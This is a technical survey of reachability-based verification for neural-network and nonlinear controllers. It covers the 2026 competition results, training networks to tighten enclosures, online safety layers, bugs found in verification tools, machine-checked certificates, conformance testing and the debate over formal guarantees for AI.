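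JuliaReach's time of 7.1 seconds on the car is also hard to compare with the other tools' times, because JuliaReach treated the disturbance as an unknown constant.

The networks are also small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, although Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation. The results therefore show little about controllers that work from camera images, for example. They also do not show how the tools perform without expert tuning. In 2024 the organisers suggested comparing the tools on unseen benchmarks with fixed settings, but in 2026 the teams still adjusted parameters for each problem.

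### Progress since 2025

The 2026 competition used the same benchmarks and hardware as in 2025, and the four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. In 2025 it verified the single pendulum with 1,400 pieces in 99 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 12 pieces and 11 seconds.

The main change was in speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code down. The rewrite cut JuliaReach's run time from 232 to 66 seconds on TORA with the ReLU network, from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum, and from 16 to 7 seconds on the car. It became slightly slower on some other benchmarks, including attitude control. JuliaReach still could not verify the quadrotor or the full docking problem, so the faster code produced no proofs for problems whose result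 had been "unknown".

The longer trend is more encouraging. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the first competition, in 2019, had five benchmarks, and the three tools that took part each verified fewer than two of them on average.

### Nonlinear systems without networks

The 2026 competition has a separate category for nonlinear systems without neural networks, which helps to distinguish the difficulty of the plant from that of the controller. *Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2026) reports results for six tools on seven benchmarks.

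In the benchmark closest to autonomous driving, a car follows a planned path through recorded traffic. A conventional feedback controller steers it, using measurements with small errors, while disturbances act on the steering and the acceleration. The car must avoid other road users and the edges of the road, and its commands must stay within limits. CORA verified this in 152 seconds and DynIbex, a tool based on affine arithmetic, in 573 seconds. JuliaReach took 32 seconds, but it again treated the disturbances as unknown constants. The benchmark allows them to change at any time.

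Some problems stay hard even without the network. One benchmark couples two Van der Pol oscillators, with a coupling strength anywhere from 1 to 3. JuliaReach verified it in 0.4 seconds. CORA needed 13 pieces and 571 seconds, partly because the uncertain coupling makes the system strongly nonlinear. Ariadne did not finish in a reasonable time because it would have needed too many pieces. CORA did better than JuliaReach on the quadrotor, so neither tool is better on every system.

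A seven-variable model of enzyme activity shows how the size of the initial set affects the results. The table gives the time in seconds and, in brackets, the final width of the enclosure in one variable.

| Tool | Start within ±0.01 | Start within ±0.05 | Start within ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 1.1 (0.003) | 0.7 (0.019) | 0.9 (0.031) |
| CORA | 9.3 (0.004) | 17 (0.042) | 248 (0.060) |
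| Ariadne | 24 (0.004) | 99 (0.029) | 299 (0.21) |
| DynIbex | 12 (0.01) | 29 (0.40) | 1,820 (2.07) |

For the largest set, CORA had to switch from linearisation to polynomialisation, and DynIbex had to split the set 64 times. PRoTECT took 4.4 seconds for each size. It searches for a barrier certificate instead of computing reachable sets. A barrier certificate is a function with a level surface that separates the initial set from the unsafe set and that no trajectory can cross. PRoTECT's result holds for all time, while the other tools stopped at t = 20.

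The most extreme difference in running time comes from a chemical reaction with three concentrations,

dx/dt = −αx + βyz,  dy/dt = αx − βyz − γy²,  dz/dt = γy².

The task is to bound the sum x + y + z at time 40 to within 0.00001. The right-hand sides of the differential equations add to zero, so the sum never changes. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, proved this in 0.2 seconds for all values of α, β and γ. The tools that propagate sets took between 25 and 6,432 seconds, depending on the tool and the parameter values. They needed thousands of small time steps because the reaction has both very fast and very slow processes.

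## Using the bounds to train controllers and to check them in operation

The competition tools analyse a controller after it has been trained. If a tool returns "unknown", the engineer can refine the analysis or change the controller, and the bounds can guide that change. A fast enough tool can also run while the system operates and check each manoeuvre before it starts.

### Differentiating an enclosure

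A program computes an enclosure from sums, products, minima and maxima, so the size of the final box is a function of the controller's weights. That function has a derivative almost everywhere, which automatic differentiation can calculate. For the system dx/dt = x + u with the controller u = −kx, a box of initial radius r₀ has the radius

r(t) = r₀·e^((1−k)t),

and the derivative of this radius with respect to k is −t·r(t). At t = 1, raising k by 0.1 therefore narrows the box by about 10%. Minimising the radius alone would raise k without limit, so training also needs a term for control effort or for the task. To keep x below a limit, the engineer can add a penalty such as max(0, b − limit), where b is the upper end of the box. This penalty is zero once the enclosure is safe.

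Harapanahalli and colleagues use immrax in this way to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright. The motor's torque may differ from the commanded torque u by up to 2%, and the equations are

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = 26.7·((1 + w)u − 0.1x₂) − 19.6 sin x₁,  w in [−0.02, 0.02].

The command at each moment is a planned torque plus a correction K(x − x_nom), where x_nom is the motion that the planned torques would produce without disturbances. An optimiser chooses the planned torques and the two numbers in K to minimise the sum of their squares and the squared widths of the box at every time step. The box must also come within 5 degrees of upright, with an angular velocity between −0.1 and 0.1, and stay there until the final time. Including the widths in the sum helped the optimiser find a solution that meets this requirement.

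Setting up and compiling the program took 148 seconds, and 100 rounds of optimisation took 2.6 seconds. The result met the constraints to within 0.00014, but this is not a strict proof because the program used Euler's method without bounding the integration error. The program also tuned a simple feedback law instead of a neural network.

### Training networks on sets

DiffReach, the tool presented in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, trains networks with the loss

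tracking error + λ·log(1 + V),

where V is the sum of the enclosure's widths over all coordinates and time steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The tracking error compares the network's commands, and the motion they cause, with recordings of an existing controller. Enclosures can be enormous early in training, and the logarithm keeps them from swamping the other term. The program also starts with a horizon of one step and lengthens it gradually.

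Training requires a new enclosure after every change to the weights, so speed matters. For a network that predicts a system's motion in discrete steps, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast on a GPU as running CROWN on all the steps together, and its bounds were only slightly looser. For a quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but up to 95% of its enclosures became infinite, which makes the training penalty infinite and leaves no usable gradient.

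The experiments used a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Across 1,000 random initial sets, training with the penalty gave much tighter enclosures than ordinary training and only slightly worse predictions and tracking. The enclosures were still loose over long horizons. For the quadrotor's controller, the enclosure's median volume was 1.9 times that of a sampled set at the original horizon and 18.6 times at a horizon five times as long. These ratios exclude runs with infinite bounds. Splitting each initial set into eight pieces lowered the ratio at the longer horizon to 6.2 and cut the share of runs with unstable bounds from 42% to 24%.

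Another approach penalises the spread of the network's output without calculating a flowpipe. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced it for networks trained on labelled examples. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to controllers that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their method trains two networks, an actor that chooses commands and a critic that predicts future reward. At each step, the program encloses all states within a distance ε of the observed state in a zonotope, and passes this set through both networks. The critic's loss is

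½(c − y)² + (η/ε)·ln(width of the output set),

where c is the centre of the critic's output set, y is the target value and η is a weight. The actor's update raises the predicted reward at the centre and shrinks the sets of commands and predictions. Wendl and colleagues report that they could verify the resulting controllers for input errors up to nine times as large as with standard training.

A penalty on the spread of commands can weaken feedback. With u = −kx, a set of states of radius r produces commands of radius kr. That radius is smallest at k = 0, but without feedback the set of states grows as eᵗ. The reward therefore has to keep k large enough. In this example, DiffReach's penalty on the reachable set pushes k upward.

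### The navigation benchmark

The competition's robot-and-obstacle benchmark tests whether set-based training makes verification easier. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other by set-based training. Both have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons.

CORA needed recursive splitting and 412 seconds to verify the ordinarily trained controller, but only 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach also needed far fewer pieces for the set-trained controller, and JuliaReach verified only the set-trained controller. immrax also verified the set-trained controller, with continuous feedback, after splitting the initial set into 225 pieces.

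Both controllers have the same robot, task and network size, so the difference comes from the trained weights. But CORA and CROWN-Reach also proved the ordinary controller safe, so on this benchmark set-based training made the proof easier but did not make an unsafe controller safe. In a similar navigation task with small errors in the measured state, Wendl and colleagues show an ordinarily trained controller hitting the obstacle, whereas they verified their own controller.

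The benchmark compares only one pair of networks, and it does not measure how quickly or smoothly they drive. Training for verifiability could reduce performance, because a controller that reacts weakly to its inputs is easier to bound but may correct errors too slowly. The DiffReach experiments showed a slight loss, and *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* describes its networks' performance as competitive. Both results come from the methods' developers. The loss could be larger on a task that needs sharp reactions.

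### Guarantees without a time limit

A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves, for any disturbance within its bounds. A box is forward invariant if the motion on every face points inward or along the face. One evaluation of the embedding system can prove this, without simulating any trajectories, by showing that no lower bound would decrease and no upper bound would increase.

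Many mechanical systems have no invariant box. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, give the example

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = u,

where x₁ is a position, x₂ a velocity and u a force. At the corner (1, 1) of the box [−1, 1]², the object is at the right-hand edge and moving right. No force can change its velocity instantly, so it leaves the box.

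A slanted set can exclude such states. With u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, define y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = −x₁ − x₂. Then

dy₁/dt = −y₁,  dy₂/dt = −2y₂,

so the parallelogram where y₁ and y₂ both lie between −0.5 and 0.5 is invariant. Its rightmost state is (1, −1.5), which is already moving left. If a disturbance w acts on the force, the equations become dy₁/dt = −y₁ + w and dy₂/dt = −2y₂ − w, and the parallelogram remains invariant as long as w stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

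Harapanahalli and Coogan also allow polytopes with more pairs of faces than the system has state variables. They write y = Hx, where each row of H gives the direction of one pair of faces, and look for an invariant box in the space of y. Because y has more entries than x, its entries are related, and the program uses these relations to trim the box before bounding the motion on each face, much as Shen used redundant variables. To evaluate the equations, the program converts y back to x with a matrix H⁺ that satisfies H⁺H = I. Every such matrix gives valid bounds, but some give tighter bounds than others.

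The training program adjusts the network's weights and H⁺ together. Its loss penalises faces where the bound allows outward motion, and it can check at every iteration whether the polytope is already invariant. Harapanahalli and Coogan report that the method handled systems with more than 50 state variables and ran faster than a leading method that samples points on the set's boundary. Their method needs only bounds on each face, and a box in 50 dimensions has 100 faces.

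A proof that a system is safe up to time T extends to all later times if the reachable set at T lies inside a safe invariant set. In the pendulum example, the target at the top serves as the safe invariant set, since Harapanahalli and colleagues assume that the pendulum is safe once it gets there. An invariant set does not show that a vehicle will reach its destination.

### Executing only verified manoeuvres

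Because the traffic on a journey is not known in advance, a car can verify one short manoeuvre at a time, together with a fallback such as braking to a standstill in a safe place. The car starts the manoeuvre only if the enclosures of both are safe. While driving, it tries to verify the next manoeuvre and a new fallback. If this check fails or takes too long, the car carries out the fallback it has already verified.

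Suppose a car travels at 10 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle 30 meters ahead and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. Driving on for one second and then stopping takes 10 + 10 = 20 meters, so the plan passes the check. One second later the obstacle is 20 meters away. The same plan would now end exactly at the obstacle, so it fails the check, and the car brakes and stops 10 meters short. A loose enclosure makes the car more cautious but still keeps it safe. If the enclosure extended 12 meters too far, the first plan would fail too, and the car would brake a second earlier.

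Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff developed such a safety layer for road vehicles in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020). It works with an existing motion planner and checks each intended trajectory against everything that other road users could do within the traffic rules. In tests on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic, the vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users. The method guarantees that the vehicle does not cause an accident, though another driver who breaks the rules still can.

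DiffReach's planner also uses reachable sets during operation, but without a verified fallback. It samples many sequences of commands, encloses the states each one could lead to, and penalizes sequences whose enclosures are too large or overlap an unsafe region. On a Kuka robot arm pushing the T-shaped block, it replanned about ten times per second, or five times with an extra step that refines the best plan. In simulation under large disturbances, it succeeded more often than a planner that used neither reachable sets nor models trained with them. However, a penalty does not forbid unsafe plans, so if every sampled sequence is unsafe, the planner still returns one. The enclosures are also computed for a learned model of the block's motion, which may differ from the real motion.

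### Controllers with safety filters

A safety filter corrects a controller's commands instead of accepting or rejecting whole manoeuvres. One common kind uses a control barrier function h, which is positive at safe states and zero on the boundary of the unsafe set. At every instant, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary, h can then no longer fall, so the safe set is forward invariant.

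A system with a safety filter can still get stuck. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) describes a robot that heads for the origin with velocity (−x₁, −5x₂). A circular obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (2, 0). At (3, 0), the controller commands the velocity (−3, 0), straight into the obstacle, and the filter cancels it. The robot stops there, and nearby trajectories end at the same point. The robot passes every avoid check but never reaches its goal, so detecting the problem requires a reach check.

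The filter solves an optimisation problem at every instant, which is hard to bound directly. Ajeyemi and colleagues therefore train a network to imitate it, enclose the states reached with the network, and enlarge the boxes to allow for the difference. If the network's correction is always within M of the filter's, and nearby trajectories separate at a rate of at most c, the boxes must grow on each side by

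ℓ·M·(e^(ct) − 1)/c,

where ℓ measures how strongly the correction affects the motion. In the example, ℓ = 1 and M = 0.19. If trajectories approach each other at a rate of 1, so that c = −1, the extra margin never exceeds 0.19. With c = 1, it would exceed 4,000 after ten seconds.

Bounding ten seconds of motion from 12 initial boxes took about 2.2 seconds and showed which boxes lead to the goal and which to the unwanted stopping point. For a second system with two safety constraints, the calculation took 2.7 seconds for nine boxes. These results are not strict proofs, because M is the largest error reported from training on a grid of about 100,000 points, and the error could be larger between those points. The calculation also uses Euler's method and does not yet include disturbances.

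### The time available

A check during operation must finish before the vehicle has to commit to its next manoeuvre. The table compares computing times with the length of motion covered, but the calculations ran on different computers. The last two rows come from *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*.

| Calculation | Motion covered (s) | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
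| Six coupled quadrotors, 72 states (DiffReach) | 2 | 0.20 |
| Ten-joint arm, 40 states, 512 pieces (DiffReach) | 1 | 0.39 |
| Robot with safety filter, 12 initial boxes | 10 | 2.2 |
| Navigation robot, set-based training (CORA) | 6 | 2.3 |
| Navigation robot, ordinary training (CORA) | 6 | 412 |
| Planar quadcopter, gradient-descent controller | 5 | 4,237 |
| Cart and pole, gradient-descent controller | 5 | 19,570 |

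With set-based training, computing the navigation robot's proof takes less time than the motion itself. That is still too slow for a robot that replans ten times per second, which has at most 0.1 seconds for each check. The gradient-descent controllers take far too long to verify during operation, even though the quadcopter's starting position was known to within 0.00001 meters. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* recommends designing the controller and its verification together, for example with shorter planning horizons and fewer gradient steps.

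Parallel hardware also makes splitting more practical during operation. For a vehicle with a neural network controller, immrax bounded 1,296 pieces in 0.2 seconds on a GPU, compared with 11 seconds on a CPU. The program must be compiled first, which can happen before the vehicle sets off.

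## What the guarantee assumes

A "verified" result is conditional on the equations, the bounds and the software being right. The table lists these assumptions, using the competition's car as the example.

| Premise | For the car | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | The car always moves in the direction it points | On ice the car slides sideways and can leave the enclosure |
| Disturbance bound | w stays within ±0.0001 | A steep hill can slow the car more than the calculation allowed |
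| Initial set | x₁ starts in [9.5, 9.55] | The proof does not cover a start at 9.6 |
| State measurement | The network reads the exact state | A wrong reading can produce a command that the calculation never considered |
| Timing | A new command takes effect every 0.2 seconds | A late command acts on a state it was not computed for |
| Software | The tool's code and arithmetic are correct | The computed set may miss reachable states |

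A false premise removes the proof but does not by itself make the system unsafe. How much harm it does depends on the system, and sometimes a small error is enough. Take

dx/dt = x² − x + w,  x(0) = 0,  w in [−0.24, 0.24].

The interval [−0.2, 0.4] is forward invariant. At x = 0.4 the highest possible rate is 0.16 − 0.4 + 0.24 = 0, and at x = −0.2 the lowest possible rate is 0.04 + 0.2 − 0.24 = 0. This proves that x never exceeds 0.4. Now suppose that w is really a constant 0.26, about 8% above its assumed bound. The equation becomes

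dx/dt = (x − 0.5)² + 0.01,

so x always increases. It passes 0.4 after 5.9 seconds and becomes infinite after 29.4 seconds. The term −x can hold the state back only if w is at most 0.25, and nothing in the proof shows how close that threshold is. An engineer can find it by repeating the calculation with wider disturbance bounds until the proof fails.

Timing can matter as much. In the earlier example dx/dt = x + u with the held command u = −2x, the state shrinks if the controller reads it every 0.1 seconds. If the controller reads it only every 1.2 seconds, each period multiplies the state by −1.32, so the state overshoots zero by more each time.

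### Errors in the calculation

Harapanahalli and colleagues did not bound rounding errors in the 2024 version of immrax, and these errors can add up. In 32-bit arithmetic, JAX's default, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.00000095 apart. Rounding the car's position near 9.5 can therefore add an error of up to half that at each step, or about 0.005 over 10,000 steps if every error has the same sign. The computed box usually extends beyond the true set by more than this, so it probably still contains the set, but the computation no longer proves that it does.

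A guarantee can also miss the error introduced by replacing a differential equation with discrete steps. Xie and Alanwar's certificates apply to a discrete-time map. For a continuous system, that map is one step of the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard numerical integrator. For dx/dt = −x and a step of 0.1, it multiplies x by 0.90483750, while the true factor is 0.90483742. Euler's method, which several of the interval experiments used, gives 0.9, an error about 59,000 times as large.

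Xie and Alanwar explain how to extend their certificates to continuous time. At each step, the program would add a set containing the difference between the map and the true solution, which gives a valid enclosure at the end of the step. It would also need to enclose the states within the step. Existing validated integrators compute both sets. Xie and Alanwar left both out because the sets would be the same for the Taylor and Chebyshev methods, and because the omitted error is far smaller than the errors they were comparing.

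Qian and Platzer found errors in two Taylor-model programs, Flow* and the integration library behind JuliaReach. They ran a version of Flow* on dx/dt = x², with starting values in [7/8, 9/8] and a single step of 1/1024. The true solution from 9/8 exceeds the computed upper bound by about 0.00000013. When they set a safety limit between the computed bound and the true value, Flow* reported "safe" although the trajectory crosses the limit. JuliaReach's library made a similar error on the same equation. The solution starting from exactly 1 reaches 8/7 at t = 1/8, about 0.0000018 above the library's upper bound, and the library gave no warning.

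Errors this small would make no practical difference to a car. But they show that the programs' output isn't always an enclosure, and nobody has shown that the same mistakes cause only small errors on other problems.

### Machine-checked integrators and certificates

One remedy is to prove the program correct with a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, did this with Isabelle/HOL. His solver combines Runge–Kutta steps with affine arithmetic, and a formal proof guarantees that its output contains the true solutions.

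Immler used his solver to check the numerical bounds in Warwick Tucker's proof, from around 1999, that the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of the atmosphere, are chaotic. The proof depended on a C++ program in which Tucker had found and fixed bugs. Immler's solver confirmed the program's bounds in 131 hours of processor time, compared with 30 for the original on a different machine. The formal development has more than 43,000 lines, while Tucker's program and its interval library have about 12,700. Less than a tenth of Immler's lines are specific to the Lorenz equations, so most of the work is reusable.

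Isabelle translates the solver into another programming language before running it, and nobody has verified that translation or the compiler, so both must be trusted. Immler also assumed that Tucker's analysis of the motion near the origin is correct, because trajectories there can take infinitely long and no step-by-step method can follow them.

*A Coq Formalization of Taylor Models and Power Series* (2024) removes rounding by using exact real computation in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and extracts programs from the proofs. *Computing Solutions for Systems of Multivariate Ordinary Differential Equations in Rocq* (Thies, 2026) covers systems of several variables.

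A verified solver is hard to keep up to date, since every improvement to the algorithm needs a new proof. Qian and Platzer's Lean checker avoids this by checking each result instead of the program, so the reachability tool can be arbitrarily complicated. The tool exports a certificate containing the Taylor model for every time step. The checker confirms that each step passes the Picard test, that the set at the end of each step lies inside the set where the next begins, and that every set meets the safety condition.

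Qian and Platzer collected 17 certificates from three tools on problems from the yearly competition. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach, eight of them at the first step. A rejected certificate can still describe a valid enclosure, but Qian and Platzer know of no other argument that would justify these nine. The checker took from 16 seconds to half an hour per accepted certificate, the longest of which had 134,888 steps. Their second checker, in KeYmaera X, relies on a smaller trusted core but needed about eight minutes for ten steps.

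The Lean checker handles only polynomial equations, which excludes the car's sine and cosine as written and any controller with tanh neurons. Users must also trust Lean's compiler and check that the formal statement describes the system they care about. Qian and Platzer used an AI model, GPT Astra, to help write the checkers, but users do not have to trust the Lean checker's author, because a formal proof of the checker's soundness guards against coding mistakes.

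Such a checker became practical in Lean only recently. *DSLean* (2026), a framework for importing other tools' results into Lean, appeared in February and used exact intervals because Lean still lacked developed results on floating-point numbers. By September, *FloatLib* (2026) had supplied the verified floating-point arithmetic that the checker uses. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) adds a library of formal definitions for control, including forward-invariant sets, with theorems that state exactly when a certificate proves invariance.

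*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* reports that, as of 2025, nobody had yet formally verified a zonotope reachability tool. Its pipeline computes an invariant set with an unverified tool, then proves the result in KeYmaera X. One zonotope lies inside another if there is a list of numbers, called a witness, that implies the containment. A fast numerical program searches for the witness, and the theorem prover checks only the witness.

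### Fitting the disturbance set to measurements

A proof assistant cannot check whether the equations describe the machine. Conformance testing addresses this by comparing the model with the machine's recorded behavior and enlarging the model's uncertainty until the model covers every recording.

Suppose a model predicts that a quantity shrinks by a tenth at each step,

xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + wₖ,  wₖ in [−α, α],

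and the engineer has to choose α. Starting from 1, the model without disturbance predicts 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. A test run gives 0.92, 0.80 and 0.74. With α = 0.02, the reachable sets are 0.9 ± 0.02, 0.81 ± 0.038 and about 0.729 ± 0.054, and each contains the measured value. The model is then reachset conformant for this run, which is the property needed to transfer a safety proof.

It still cannot reproduce the run. Going from 0.92 to 0.80 requires a disturbance of 0.80 − 0.828 = −0.028, so α would have to be at least 0.028. Trace conformance, the stricter requirement that the model reproduce entire runs, matters for specifications that link different times, such as "if the speed exceeds the limit, it drops again within two seconds".

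In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) use linear programming to find small sets of this kind for nonlinear models. Their method can place the uncertainty in the initial state, the inputs, the equations or the measurements, and they tested it on data from an industrial robot. It leaves the underlying equations unchanged, so an engineer can still interpret them physically.

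The result is only evidence about the machine, because a future run may need a larger disturbance than any run so far. If an engineer sets α to the largest value needed in 99 independent test runs, the chance that one more run under the same conditions needs a larger value is at most 1 in 100. This bound assumes that the conditions stay the same, so 99 runs on dry roads give no such bound for ice. As the example with w = 0.26 showed, a slightly larger disturbance can be much more dangerous.

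*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that the later safety proof must use the same reachability algorithm as the conformance test, or a more conservative one. A loose algorithm might cover all recordings with α = 0.01 only because its sets are too large. A tighter algorithm with the same α could then compute sets that exclude behavior the engineer has already measured.

Machines also change during development. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) prove that conformant models of separate parts remain conformant when engineers connect them in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, though the guarantee for the whole system is again statistical. If a system has five parts with four variants each, engineers need to model only 20 parts instead of 4⁵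 = 1,024 complete systems. The researchers demonstrate the method on a test bench for car brakes, where they also model a hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone.

### When the controller sees only an estimate

Most of the proofs in earlier sections let the controller read the exact state. A real controller works from sensors. If u = −2x reads x + e instead of x, the system dx/dt = x + u becomes

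dx/dt = −x − 2e.

A constant error of 0.1 pushes the state to −0.2 instead of 0. A reachability tool can treat the error e as another disturbance if someone can bound it.

A camera's output is hard to bound because nobody has a formula for all the images a runway can produce. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) bound only the error in the state estimated from the images. Their aircraft taxis at 5 meters per second, and a network estimates its sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera. They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and checked whether the aircraft could get 10 meters from the centerline within 20 seconds.

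The controller is safe for error bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the measured errors. It fails at 99.7%, though other settings of its two gains pass. A 20-second run at ten images per second uses 200 images, so if the errors were independent, about 47% of runs would include at least one error from the remaining 0.32%. One such error would rarely push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof does not cover runs that contain one. Real cameras may also produce errors that the simulator's images do not.

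Lin and colleagues also studied a lunar rover whose position error grows by up to 0.1 meters per second in each direction while its headlights are off. Their method computes how long the rover can safely drive before it must switch them on. In a similar test with fixed error bounds, NNV 2.0, a set-propagation tool, produced sets of potentially unsafe states 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from the Hamilton–Jacobi method. The grid that makes the Hamilton–Jacobi result this tight is practical only for systems with few state coordinates, such as the three here. The proof also assumes that errors in the grid solution are negligible.

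### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar guarantees for advanced AI systems in general. These would require a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of the acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. For a car, these are the equations with their disturbance bounds, the unsafe set and the reachability tool.

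Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that models of the physical world are too weak to support strong claims about it. He thinks proofs can at best cover rough approximations of physical behavior over short periods. He adds that the necessary data on initial conditions would be very hard to collect for something as complex as a living organism, and that a proof about a machine is worth little without inspections to confirm that the machine matches it.

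The proposal already contains part of the reply, since it offers guarantees only relative to the world model and allows that model to include uncertainty. The model has to include everything that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict which possibility will occur, so a disturbance set can account for much that is unknown. The system can also check its measurements against the enclosure while it runs and switch to a fallback when they fall outside it, though this helps only if the fallback is still safe after the model has failed.

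A guarantee about a real system therefore requires a model loose enough to include everything the system can do, yet tight enough to prove something useful. Such a model is plausible for a car, because tire friction limits how fast it can change course. Nobody has a comparable limit on how people will respond to what an AI tells them. The results in earlier sections support Dickson's view of the current state of the art, since most cover seconds of motion and small networks. They also show that guarantees relative to a model can be useful, because the tools found real faults in several benchmark controllers.

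### What regulators accept

Aviation authorities already accept formal proofs as part of the evidence for conventional software. In Advisory Circular 20-115D (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration recognizes the software standard DO-178C and its formal-methods supplement, DO-333, as an acceptable means of compliance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in AMC 20-115D. Under DO-333, a formal analysis can replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true, and the applicant must justify every assumption. Some tests on the actual flight computer are still required.

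These documents cover whether code meets its requirements, not whether a model of the aircraft's motion is right. They fit neural networks badly, because a network's behavior comes from training data instead of from requirements that an engineer can trace line by line. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which is non-binding guidance for early applicants, includes formal methods among the possible ways of verifying a trained model. EASA had studied this with Collins Aerospace in *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (2023), using a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings.

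Road-vehicle rules rely more on audits and tests. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires track tests, public-road tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, also accepts simulation if the manufacturer shows it is credible. A reachability proof could support the safety analysis in either procedure, but it would not replace the physical tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so no federal authority has to approve such a proof before a car goes on sale.
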